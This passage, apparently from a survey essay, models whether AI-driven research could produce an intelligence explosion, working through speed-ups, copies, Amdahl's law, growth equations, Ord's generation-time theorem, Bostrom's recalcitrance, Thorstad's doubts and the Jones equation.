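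He thought strong superhumanity would be profoundly different, and that guesses about the world after the Singularity should start from it. He illustrated the difference with a dog that lives through a thousand years of accelerated life, but allowed that the result might change if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

The dog example shows that speed cannot supply a missing ability, but it is a poor model of a fast scientist, who already has the abilities that science needs. A mind running about 5,200 times as fast as a person would do a century of thinking in a week. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) suggests that a machine running at 1,000 times human speed could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in one day. That day would contain 24,000 hours of thought, or about eight years of eight-hour days, close to the nine years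 between Einstein's leaving school and his first paper on relativity. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) says that a copy of a human brain running at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

Minds that think faster than people but no better could produce better minds only if people could eventually have done so themselves. If human researchers would have needed 300 years to build a superintelligence, equally able minds running 100 times as fast could do it in three, provided that everything else in the laboratory kept pace.

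### Copies as a substitute for speed

Copying a trained AI is much easier than making it think faster. By Bostrom's definition, given on the EA Forum, a large group is a collective superintelligence if it outperforms any existing mind across many very general domains. *Superintelligence 5* points out that the different forms of superintelligence are initially good at different tasks, even if each could eventually create the others.

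A fast mind can usually replace a group by doing each member's work in turn. The reverse is true only if the group's members can work at the same time, and they must also spend effort on communication. Group members may have the advantage of approaching a problem in different ways, although a single fast mind could try those approaches one after another.

Suppose a project needs ten insights, each of which depends on the one before, and a researcher has a 1% chance of finding the next insight in any month. The table shows the average time to find all ten, assuming the copies search independently and each attempt takes a mind of normal speed at least a month.

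| Multiplier | With that many copies | With one mind that many times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 years | 83 years |
| 10 | 8.7 years | 8.3 years |
| 100 | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1,000,000 | 10 months | 44 minutes |

Up to a point, adding copies helps nearly as much as adding speed. Beyond about a thousand copies, more add almost nothing, because ten attempts still have to happen one after another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that extra copies don't help with insight at all, whereas a mind 100 times as fast could have a year's worth of insights in a few days. The claim about copies seems too strong, since several people looking in different places often find something sooner than one person would. But it does apply to copies that all try the same ideas in the same order.

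One weakness of today's AI systems is that copies of a model share its biases, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Unlike new human colleagues, copies start with everything the original knows and can share code and results without years of training.

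Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools can let more researchers work usefully at once. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes together, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar.

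If such tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual models of an explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, Trammell finds that an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

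Evidence from human groups is mixed. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky reports that the team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky admits that the result is weaker evidence because Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions.

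Hutter sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it isn't obvious that the colony would keep getting more intelligent as it grew. Solomonoff thought that two experts sharing one head would achieve more than two sharing a room. People can exchange only what they can put into words, while the parts of one large machine could have full access to each other. He therefore thought that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity would be much more than *n* times as productive.

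Yudkowsky's impression is that an extra decade helps science much more than extra scientists do. Artificial researchers will face the same limit if this is because discoveries must build on one another, but they might avoid much of it if the cause is bureaucracy or researchers who defend old theories until they retire. He leans towards the second explanation, but says that the sociology of science is not his field. Adding researchers also has limited value when they are weak. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of first-year students, since it is hard to believe that enough of them would do better AI research than one outstanding scientist.

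### Sandberg's limiting factors

After a workshop on intelligence explosions, the futurist Anders Sandberg listed seven things that might limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. Loosemore quotes the list and argues that none of them would prevent a roughly thousandfold gain.

| Limiting factor | Loosemore's reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth rate | Human-level AI would transform the economy, whatever its earlier growth rate |
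| Availability of investment | Companies and governments would compete to pay for it |
| Gathering of empirical information | More and better researchers would find faster ways to experiment |
| Software complexity | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Hardware demands | Scarce hardware would limit copying at first, but would become cheaper |
| Bandwidth | Researchers can divide most of the work, so they would rarely have to wait for each other |
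| Delays from the speed of light | Brain signals are so slow that there is plenty of room for improvement |

The reply about software is weaker than it looks because it relies on faster hardware, and Yudkowsky's figures suggest that individual processors stopped getting much faster years before Loosemore wrote. Extra chips would make an AI think faster only if it could divide each thought among them. Yudkowsky also couldn't rule out that the first advanced AI would think slowly despite using a large share of the available computing power.

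Loosemore's argument about the speed of light is stronger, at least for a thousandfold gain. A nerve signal takes about a thousandth of a second to cross the brain. In a mind running 1,000 times as fast, the proportional delay would be a millionth of a second. Light travels 300 metres in that time, so the machine could fill a large building. At a million times human speed, light would cover only 30 centimetres in the proportional time, so the machine would have to be about as compact as a brain or have longer delays between its parts.

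Experiments are the most serious item on the list. Loosemore argues that laboratories complain about the cost and shortage of scientists, not about the slowness of nature, and that reaching both limits at once would be a strange coincidence. But a sensible laboratory spends money on staff and equipment until an extra dollar on either brings the same benefit, so it would be normal for both to limit progress.

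### Steps that take as long as before

Suppose a research project consists of 11 months of thinking and a one-month experiment. If the researchers think 100 times as fast, the thinking takes a little over three days, but the experiment still takes a month. The project now takes 1.11 months instead of 12, so it goes 10.8 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast thinking, it could go only 12 times as fast.

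In general, if thinking took up a fraction *f* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*f*/*s* + 1 − *f*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The result depends heavily on how much of the work was thinking to begin with.

| Thinking before a one-month experiment | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | If 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
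| 1 month | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5 months | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 11 months | 5.7 | 10.8 | 12 |
| 99 months | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A month-long step in every round would also remove the infinity from the speed explosion, though speed could still double about once a month.

Fields of research differ in the same way. Yudkowsky puts mathematics at one extreme, since it needs almost nothing but thinking. He puts particle physics and parts of astronomy at the other, since researchers there schedule every minute on the equipment. He expects that astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. He argues that most fields are closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the main limit, researchers would use them around the clock.

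This is good evidence that somewhat faster researchers would get more done, but not that researchers 100 times as fast would get 100 times as much done. A laboratory that uses its instruments for eight hours a day could run them for three times as long, but after that it would need more instruments or better ones. Yudkowsky accepts that building new instruments takes longer than writing new software, and that this could slow an explosion.

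At 100 times human speed, a researcher would experience a one-month experiment as more than eight years, and could spend that time getting more out of old data or designing a shorter experiment. If the experiment in the 12-month project took a week instead of a month, the project's overall speedup would be about 35 times instead of 10.8. Yudkowsky suggests picturing a civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, working out the quickest route to better tools.

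In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the overall effect on AI research. They compare a company with 4,000 human staff to one with the same compute and 200,000 artificial researchers, each as good as the best human researchers and 50 times as fast. Greenblatt's best guess is that the automated company would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast. He assumes that 50 times as many workers are only about three times as useful, because so many cannot all work productively in parallel.

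To support the guess, Greenblatt imagines a company that gets one week instead of a year, with 800 staff, nobody of above-average ability, and the same total compute. Most people would expect such a company to achieve far less, perhaps under a tenth as much. If slowing researchers down would do that much harm, he argues, speeding them up should do a similar amount of good, unless today's companies happen to be right at the point where extra speed stops helping. They might be, for the reason that applies to laboratories. A company that has balanced its spending on staff and compute could lose more from slower staff than it would gain from faster staff. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because AI researchers have kept making progress while their compute grew more than ten-millionfold in about 12 years.

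## Whether the gains must accelerate

Greenblatt's automated company would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast as a human one, but that pace could stay constant. Progress accelerates only if each improvement makes later ones come sooner or be larger. Different kinds of Singularity need different amounts of this feedback. If ability is to reach infinity by a definite date, the rounds of improvement must become shorter without limit, although the gain in each round can shrink. A steady fast pace may be enough for ability to far exceed the human level within a few years.

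### Growth proportional to a power of ability

Most recent models of this feedback come from economics. They treat ability as a number, *A*, that grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^*p*

Here *k* sets the overall pace and *p* sets the strength of the feedback. When *p* is 0, ability doesn't affect progress, so growth is linear. When *p* is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. When *p* is 1, doubling ability doubles the yearly gain, so growth is exponential. When *p* is above 1, doubling ability more than doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. In the table, ability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 a year.

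| *p* | Yearly gain when ability doubles | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 1 million | Years to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 99 | 999,999 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as large | 18 | 1,998 | never |
| 1 | 2 times as large | 4.6 | 13.8 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.1 times as large | 3.7 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as large | 1.8 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 times as large | 0.99 | 0.999999 | 1 |

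Changing *k* would multiply all these times by the same factor. The last column changes abruptly from never to a definite date once *p* passes 1, but the times to reach 100 change smoothly. Exponential growth reaches 100 in 4.6 years, and raising *p* to 1.1 shortens that only to 3.7. Whether *p* is just above or just below 1 therefore makes little difference to when machines will be 100 times as able as people.

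In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) recalls his surprise that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. He then found that any exponent above 1 produces one, though exponents closer to 1 delay it. With the starting values in the table, the singularity is 100 years away for an exponent of 1.01 and 1,000 years away for 1.001.

The growth rule doesn't have to hold exactly. Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, considered ability that always grows at a rate of at least *a* · *A*^*p*, with *p* above 1. They proved that it reaches infinity within a time of at most

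*A*₀^(1 − *p*) / (*a* · (*p* − 1))

where *A*₀ is the starting level. If *a* and *A*₀ are both 1, this is 1/(*p* − 1), which gives the dates in the last column. They also proved that when *p* is 1 or less, ability stays finite at every date, even if *a* rises over time, as long as *a* stays below some limit. If more hardware raised *a*, exponential growth would speed up, but a limited amount of hardware could not turn it into a singularity.

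### How long it takes to reach infinity

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, questions the assumption that growth follows a power of ability. Power laws are convenient, but under them all super-exponential growth leads to a finite-time singularity, which isn't true of growth in general.

Suppose instead that ability grows at a rate *f*(*A*), where *f* can be any function that stays above zero. Just as a journey's time is its distance divided by its speed, a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times for every small gain from the starting level upwards gives

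time to infinity = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*)

Ability passes every finite level before a definite date if and only if this integral is finite. Anbar Jafari and colleagues use the same test under its mathematical name, the Osgood condition.

The table shows how many years ability takes to double, double again and so on, starting from 1, under three growth rules. In the rules, "log" is the natural logarithm.

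| Growth rate | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | no finite total |
| *A* · (1 + log *A*) | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.09 | no finite total |
| *A*² | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 1 year |

With the logarithmic rule, which Moravec tried, each doubling is quicker than the last, so growth is super-exponential. But the tenth doubling takes about a tenth of a year and the hundredth about a hundredth, and times that shrink this slowly have no finite total. In the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, the third and fourth terms together exceed 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. Ability is 5.6 after one year, 595 after two, about 194 million after three and about 2 followed by 23 zeros after four, but it never becomes infinite. Ord's simpler rule, *A* log *A*, behaves the same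 way.

Ord gives an example of how a logarithm might arise. Suppose AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of their number, *A*. Total progress is then proportional to *A* log *A*. Kurzweil preferred this rule for similar reasons, according to Ord, and because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

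The range of growth rules between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. Moravec found that squaring the logarithmic factor produces a singularity again, at the end of year 1. Ord accepts that duplicated work, or ideas becoming harder to find, could easily push a real process out of this range. If ability fed back continuously, he would regard the range as little more than an interesting footnote.

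A singularity also doesn't guarantee much growth before the final moment. Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate of e^(*A* − 1), where e is about 2.72. It reaches infinity at the end of year 1, but a day before that it is only 6.9, and a second before it is about 18. The logarithmic rule never reaches infinity, but it passes 18 well before the end of year 2 and keeps growing. If real growth stops following the equation before the last second, the process without a singularity could easily be the more dramatic one.

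### Improvement in rounds

These equations assume that every gain in ability immediately raises the rate of progress. In practice, a new AI system cannot help design its successor until it has been built. Designing a chip, training a model and rewriting the software around it all take time, so the benefit arrives in steps. Ord compares this to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the feedback gets louder in steps of that length. The steps in AI research can last for months or years.

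Suppose that each round lasts a year and adds the square of current ability. If ability starts at 1, the first three rounds add 1, 4 and 36, raising it to 2, then 6, then 42.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | 3,263,442 |
| Average doubling time over the past year, in months | | 12 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

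After ten rounds, ability is a 209-digit number, but it is still finite, because a finite number plus its square is finite. A finite number of rounds can't produce an infinite total, however quickly the gains grow. The continuous version of the rule, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², reaches infinity at the end of year 1, when the version with yearly rounds has reached only 2.

The two versions differ because each gain in the continuous version starts to contribute at once, so ability compounds infinitely many times within the year. Shorter rounds bring the versions closer together. If each round lasts a tenth of a year and adds a tenth of the square of current ability, ability passes a million after 1.6 years. With hundredths instead of tenths, it does so after 1.08 years, and in the continuous version just before the end of year 1. But there is no singularity for any fixed length of round, however short.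 Anbar Jafari and colleagues obtain their continuous equations by letting the time between updates shrink to zero.

The bottom row of the table also shows why a falling doubling time is a poor sign of a singularity: the doubling time falls towards zero even though every round takes a year. Doubling time combines how much a round achieves with how long it lasts, so a loop that doubles ability in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two seconds. Ord argues that whether a singularity is possible depends only on the length of the round, which he calls the generation time.

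Rising percentages can mislead in the same way. Ord imagines growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued for two years, ability would rise about 81-million-fold, which most people would call an explosion. Ability would still be finite in every later month, however long the pattern continued.

### Rounds that get shorter

In principle the rounds could shorten as the systems improve, because a faster designer finishes sooner. Ord's main theorem gives the conditions under which this produces a finite-time singularity. Ability passes every finite level before a definite date if both of these are true, and only then:

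- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains of all the rounds add up to more than any finite total.

Suppose the generation times add up to four years and the gains have no finite total. Then infinitely many rounds finish before the end of year 4, and one of them takes ability past any given level. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so ability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, ability never rises above a fixed level, even after infinitely many rounds.

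Neither condition requires the gains to grow. Adding 1 in every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3. The requirement on time is much stricter, and larger gains can't make up for failing it. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of recursive self-improvement, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next. They expect the increasing resources needed to validate improvements to be one possible limit on the pace.

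Ord illustrates the difference with two extreme cases. In the first, each round multiplies ability by 2^*A*, and the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. There is no singularity, because these times have no finite total. In the second, the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but the generation time of round *n* is 1/*n*^1.01. These times shrink slightly faster, which is enough to give them a finite total, so there is a singularity.

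If the first round lasts a year and ability starts at 1, the enormous gains take ability to 2, 8 and then 2,048 in less than two years, and to a number with 620 digits about three months later. With the tiny gains, the singularity comes after about 100 years. Ability passes 100 only after about 63 years and 5 × 10⁴² rounds, the last of which takes roughly 10⁻³⁶ seconds. No physical process could do this. The theorem correctly identifies which process reaches infinity, but for any purpose short of infinity, the process without a singularity is far more explosive.

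Chalmers credits Solomonoff with an argument for a speed explosion in which speed doubles and the generation time halves in every round. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec worked out how much of this improvement the argument needs. He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computers get exponentially faster, as they did under Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips improving by a constant factor every year or two. If the computers add the knowledge themselves, at a rate proportional to their speed, there is a singularity.

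Moravec thought the assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and takes computation to search through, so he weakened it. Growth is exponential if total computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, but it still leads to a singularity if computing power grows as the square of knowledge. That could happen if knowledge increased both the power of each computer and the number of computers.

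The same threshold applies to rounds. Suppose every generation needs the same amount of thinking to produce the next. If generation *n* thinks *n* times as fast as the first, the time per round shrinks as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which is too slow for infinitely many rounds to fit in a finite time. If it thinks *n*² times as fast, the time per round shrinks as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. In that case, if the first round takes two years, infinitely many rounds take about 3.3 years in total. The threshold lies between these two growth rates, just above *n* log *n*.

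In the *n*² case, the percentage gains in speed get smaller. The eleventh generation is 21% faster than the tenth, but generation 101 is only 2% faster than generation 100. So as far as speed alone goes, even a Singularity in the strict sense would not require the percentage gains to grow or even stay constant. It would still need an endless series of improvements that shortened every part of the round, including manufacturing and experiments.

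### How short a round can get

Several loops could contribute to better AI, and they run at very different speeds. Ord gives three examples. Finding a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Designing a better way to pretrain a model, which is the main stage of its training, takes months. An agent can redesign its own scaffold, the program that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, ranks the delays similarly, with the shortest in software and the longest in building new chip factories.

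The shortest loop does not set the generation time of the whole process. A scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so an agent that rewrites its scaffold every few seconds will soon run out of improvements unless the model inside it also changes. Ord expects each fast loop to level off in this way until the slower ones make progress.

Training is the slow step in the software loop. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that training a leading model then took about three months and that leading models came out one to two years apart. If better algorithms make training twice as efficient, a developer can train a better model in the same time or an equally good model in half the time.

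Suppose AI systems do the research, and AI software has to double in efficiency five times before they improve it at twice the pace. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the developer must also halve the training time, which uses up one more doubling. Progress therefore needs six doublings instead of five to double its pace, so it still accelerates, but about 20% more slowly. In a more extreme case, where one doubling would be enough without retraining, retraining raises the requirement to two, so the delay matters much more.

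This is a good reply to the claim that retraining prevents acceleration altogether, but it doesn't show that acceleration can continue to infinity. The calculation assumes that developers can keep halving the training time by using each efficiency gain to do less computation, and can divide the remaining work among enough chips. As the training time fell to an hour, a minute or a second, they would eventually reach steps that nobody could shorten further. Ord thinks that every loop probably has a minimum duration.

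### What happens when the rounds stop shrinking

Suppose each round raises ability by 10%, and the generation time starts at 24 months and halves with every round until it reaches a minimum of one month.

| Round | Length in months | Months since the start | Ability | Growth per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 1.10 | 5% |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 1.21 | 10% |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 1.33 | 21% |
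| 4 | 3 | 45 | 1.46 | 46% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 1.61 | 114% |
| 6 | 1 | 47.5 | 1.77 | 214% |
| 17 | 1 | 58.5 | 5.05 | 214% |
| 49 | 1 | 90.5 | 107 | 214% |

Growth is super-exponential for almost four years, then exponential, with ability multiplying by about 3.1 every year. Ability passes 100 after seven and a half years, compared with 98 years if the rounds had stayed at 24 months. Without the minimum round length, ability would reach infinity after four years.

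Nearly all of the rise in ability happens after the acceleration has ended. When the rounds reach their minimum length, ability is only about 61% above its starting level. The acceleration determines the later pace, which depends heavily on that minimum. Ability would take about 26 years to pass 100 if rounds could not be shorter than six months, but under five years if they could shrink to a week. Larger gains can also compensate for longer rounds over a finite range. If each round doubled ability, it would pass 100 in five and a half years even with a six-month minimum.

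The acceleration lasts longer if the rounds shorten more gradually. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 31 rounds and about 19 years for a round to shrink to a month. By then ability has risen about 19-fold, and it passes 100 about a year and a half later.

If each round adds a fixed 0.1 to ability instead of 10%, growth becomes linear once the rounds stop getting shorter, and ability takes about 86 years to reach 100. With a minimum generation time, an explosion therefore requires percentage gains in quality that do not fade. Fading gains could still produce an infinity if the rounds kept getting shorter.

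Ord thinks it quite plausible that growth becomes exponential again after the acceleration, and describes how the whole explosion might go. At first human researchers drive progress at its usual exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds shorten towards machine speeds and the growth rate climbs. Once the research is fully automated and the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually ability approaches some ceiling and the curve flattens. Growth is super-exponential only while AI is taking over the work, and even then the growth rate rises more slowly towards the end.

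### What models with rounds leave out

Models with separate rounds are simplifications too. They treat AI research as a single series of rounds, with the whole gain from each arriving at its end. In practice, developers keep looking for better algorithms while a new model trains. Forethought adds that some improvements don't need a new model. Better prompts, better use of tools and cheaper ways of running a model can raise the output of an AI workforce as soon as someone finds them. When many loops of different lengths overlap, their combined progress is closer to a smooth curve than to a series of jumps, which favours continuous equations.

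Overlap between rounds makes progress smoother but does not remove the delays. Ord considers a continuous model in which the rate of progress depends on ability a fixed time earlier, say a month. Ability then rises smoothly, but there is still no singularity. During the first month, the rate depends only on levels from before the start, which are all finite, so ability is finite at the end of the month. The same reasoning applies to every later month. A singularity would need the delays to shrink to nothing, just as rounds would have to in a step-by-step model. Anyone who expects a singularity from a continuous model has to identify a loop that has no minimum delay and could keep raising ability by itself.

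A better defence of continuous models is that they can be useful without being right about infinity. When ability grew at a rate proportional to its square, and improvements came in rounds of a hundredth of a year instead of continuously, ability passed a million only about a month later. So a continuous model that predicts a singularity in a year could be wrong about the singularity but nearly right about the timing of gains up to a millionfold.

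The approximation fails when the rounds are long compared with the model's predicted doubling times. In one of Forethought's examples, AI systems have just taken over AI research, and their pace doubles with every three doublings of software efficiency. If improvements take effect instantly, software efficiency reaches infinity in about five months. If the systems need continual retraining, this takes about 16 months when the initial training run took 100 days, and about ten months when it took 30 days. A forecast of an explosion within a few months therefore depends on training runs that are already short, or on large improvements that do not need retraining.

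### Speed without acceleration

A process can be dangerously fast without a singularity, or even acceleration. In Ord's example of a steady tenfold speed-up, if human research would have produced ability *A*(*t*) after *t* years, the faster research produces *A*(10*t*). Ability that would have doubled every year now grows 1,024-fold every year, and progress that would have slowed down still does, but sooner.

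A decade of progress in a year would give companies, governments and safety researchers a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability. It would also widen the gaps between competitors, because a developer three months behind the leader would be two and a half years behind at the old pace. If ability doubled every year at the old pace, a three-month lead would go from making the leader 19% more capable than the follower to making it more than five times as capable.

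A constant speed-up could also be enough for an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's moderate sense. His series of 10% gains would take 98 years to reach 100 times the starting level at the original pace, but under ten years at ten times that pace, and about five years at 20 times, which was Greenblatt's guess. The pace has to increase only once, when AI takes over the research. After that, both the pace and the percentage gain can stay constant.

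Sustaining ten times the old pace may be harder than it sounds, because human researchers' resources grew as they made progress. To follow the same path ten times as fast with the same mix of inputs, developers would need about 12 years' growth in compute, more than ten-millionfold, in a little over 14 months. Chip factories cannot supply that much compute, so better software and more AI labour would have to make up the difference.

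## Whether improvements get harder faster than researchers get better

Like scarce compute, what economists call diminishing returns could slow the loop down. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. This is the main obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but it slows progress only if the work needed for each improvement in AI grows faster than the ability of AI systems to do it. In that case, progress will slow even when machines do all the research.

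### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the contest as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If a system designs its own improvements, and its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, then constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Growth faster than exponential requires recalcitrance to fall.

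In Bostrom's worked example, people alone would double a system's intelligence every 18 months. The system then contributes too, at first with as much effort as they do, while recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) falls in inverse proportion to its intelligence. By Thorstad's account, the first doubling takes seven and a half months. Intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level just before the end of month 18, when it becomes infinite in the model.

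Bostrom offered several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, but Thorstad finds none of them sufficient. Some involve ordinary improvements, such as simplifying the first simulated brain, giving an AI a whole library to learn from, or running it on better hardware. Thorstad thinks such gains are plausible but sees no sign that they would be large and lasting enough. He notes that people already have the Library of Congress, and their gains from it have been limited. Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might be all that is missing, or that a system might improve rapidly once it could apply general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad replies that these suggestions restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

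Bostrom took Moore's law as a sign that a roughly constant effort had been doubling the capacity of computers every 18 months. Thorstad disputes this, citing a calculation by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that research productivity (the progress made by a given amount of research) fell 18-fold in semiconductors between 1971 and 2014. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law only by using far more labour and capital.

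Bostrom was therefore wrong that effort was constant. But Thorstad also concludes that recalcitrance rose, which doesn't follow, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort behind each added unit and Bloom's figure measures the effort behind each doubling. If transistor counts doubled every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971. It took 18 times the research, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Thorstad can still reply that transistors are a poor measure of intelligence, and much of his case depends on that claim.

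### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins his general case by arguing that it would take extraordinary evidence to show that growth will continue until machines surpass people as far as people surpass mice, because such growth would be extraordinary. Fast early growth isn't enough. For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing in the same way. Growth slowed instead, and there are about eight billion people today.

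His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are shrewder and live further down. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields dropped by 15%.

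He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Better hardware requires mines, factories, machinery and energy, and he doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. His fourth reason is that chips face physical limits. They overheat if they draw too much power, and the best ones have transistors only about ten atoms wide. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on many tests of performance, although that comparison depends on the scale used.

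Artificial researchers may forget less than people and specialise less narrowly, but Thorstad argues that they too would find progress harder once the easiest discoveries had been made, because the remaining ideas are harder for any researcher to find. Even a mild decline in research productivity would compound into a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

This seems right, but falling research productivity slows progress only if the number of researchers doesn't grow enough to offset it. The chip industry offset an 18-fold fall by hiring and spending more. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement would itself enlarge the research workforce.

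### A race between two doublings

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration without more compute or human researchers. In their simplest example, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. Each time the researchers write enough papers, their software becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run twice as many researchers. The first doubling takes two papers, and later doublings get harder at a rate that differs between two versions of the example.

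| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if the number triples | Months taken | Papers needed if the number rises by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, it takes 50% longer, and progress fizzles out. If each requires only one and a half times as many, it takes 25% less time, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The workforce doubles each time, so doublings get faster only if the work they require grows by less than a factor of two.

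### The Jones equation

Most estimates describe this race with a more general model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful research one unit of compute yields, and *L* is the amount of research labour.

Suppose to begin with that every researcher raises efficiency by the same small percentage each year, whatever has gone before:

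d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L* · *A*

The constant δ sets how productive each researcher is. A team of constant size would then produce exponential growth forever. Jones's equation corrects this in two ways.

Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and get in each other's way. The equation therefore replaces *L* with *L*^λ, where λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

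Improvements also get harder as efficiency rises. The equation includes this by dividing by *A*^β. If β is 0.5, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same team can achieve afterwards. Together the two corrections give

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1 − β)

or, dividing both sides by *A*,

growth rate of *A* = δ · *L*^λ / *A*^β

If *L* is constant and β is above zero, the growth rate keeps falling. Human researchers have been in this position and have sustained exponential progress only by increasing their numbers.

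*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out what happens when AI supplies the labour. The amount of AI labour is then the compute available for research, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *C* · *A*. Substituting this gives

growth rate of *A* = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(λ − β)

Better software now has two opposite effects. It supplies more labour, which raises the growth rate by *A*^λ, and it uses up easy improvements, which lowers it by *A*^β. With compute fixed, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state this as

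*r* = λ / β > 1

and call *r* the returns to research. It is the number of times that efficiency doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles once. In terms of the general rule in which ability grows as *A*^*p*, the exponent *p* is 1 + λ − β, so *p* passes 1 exactly when *r* does.

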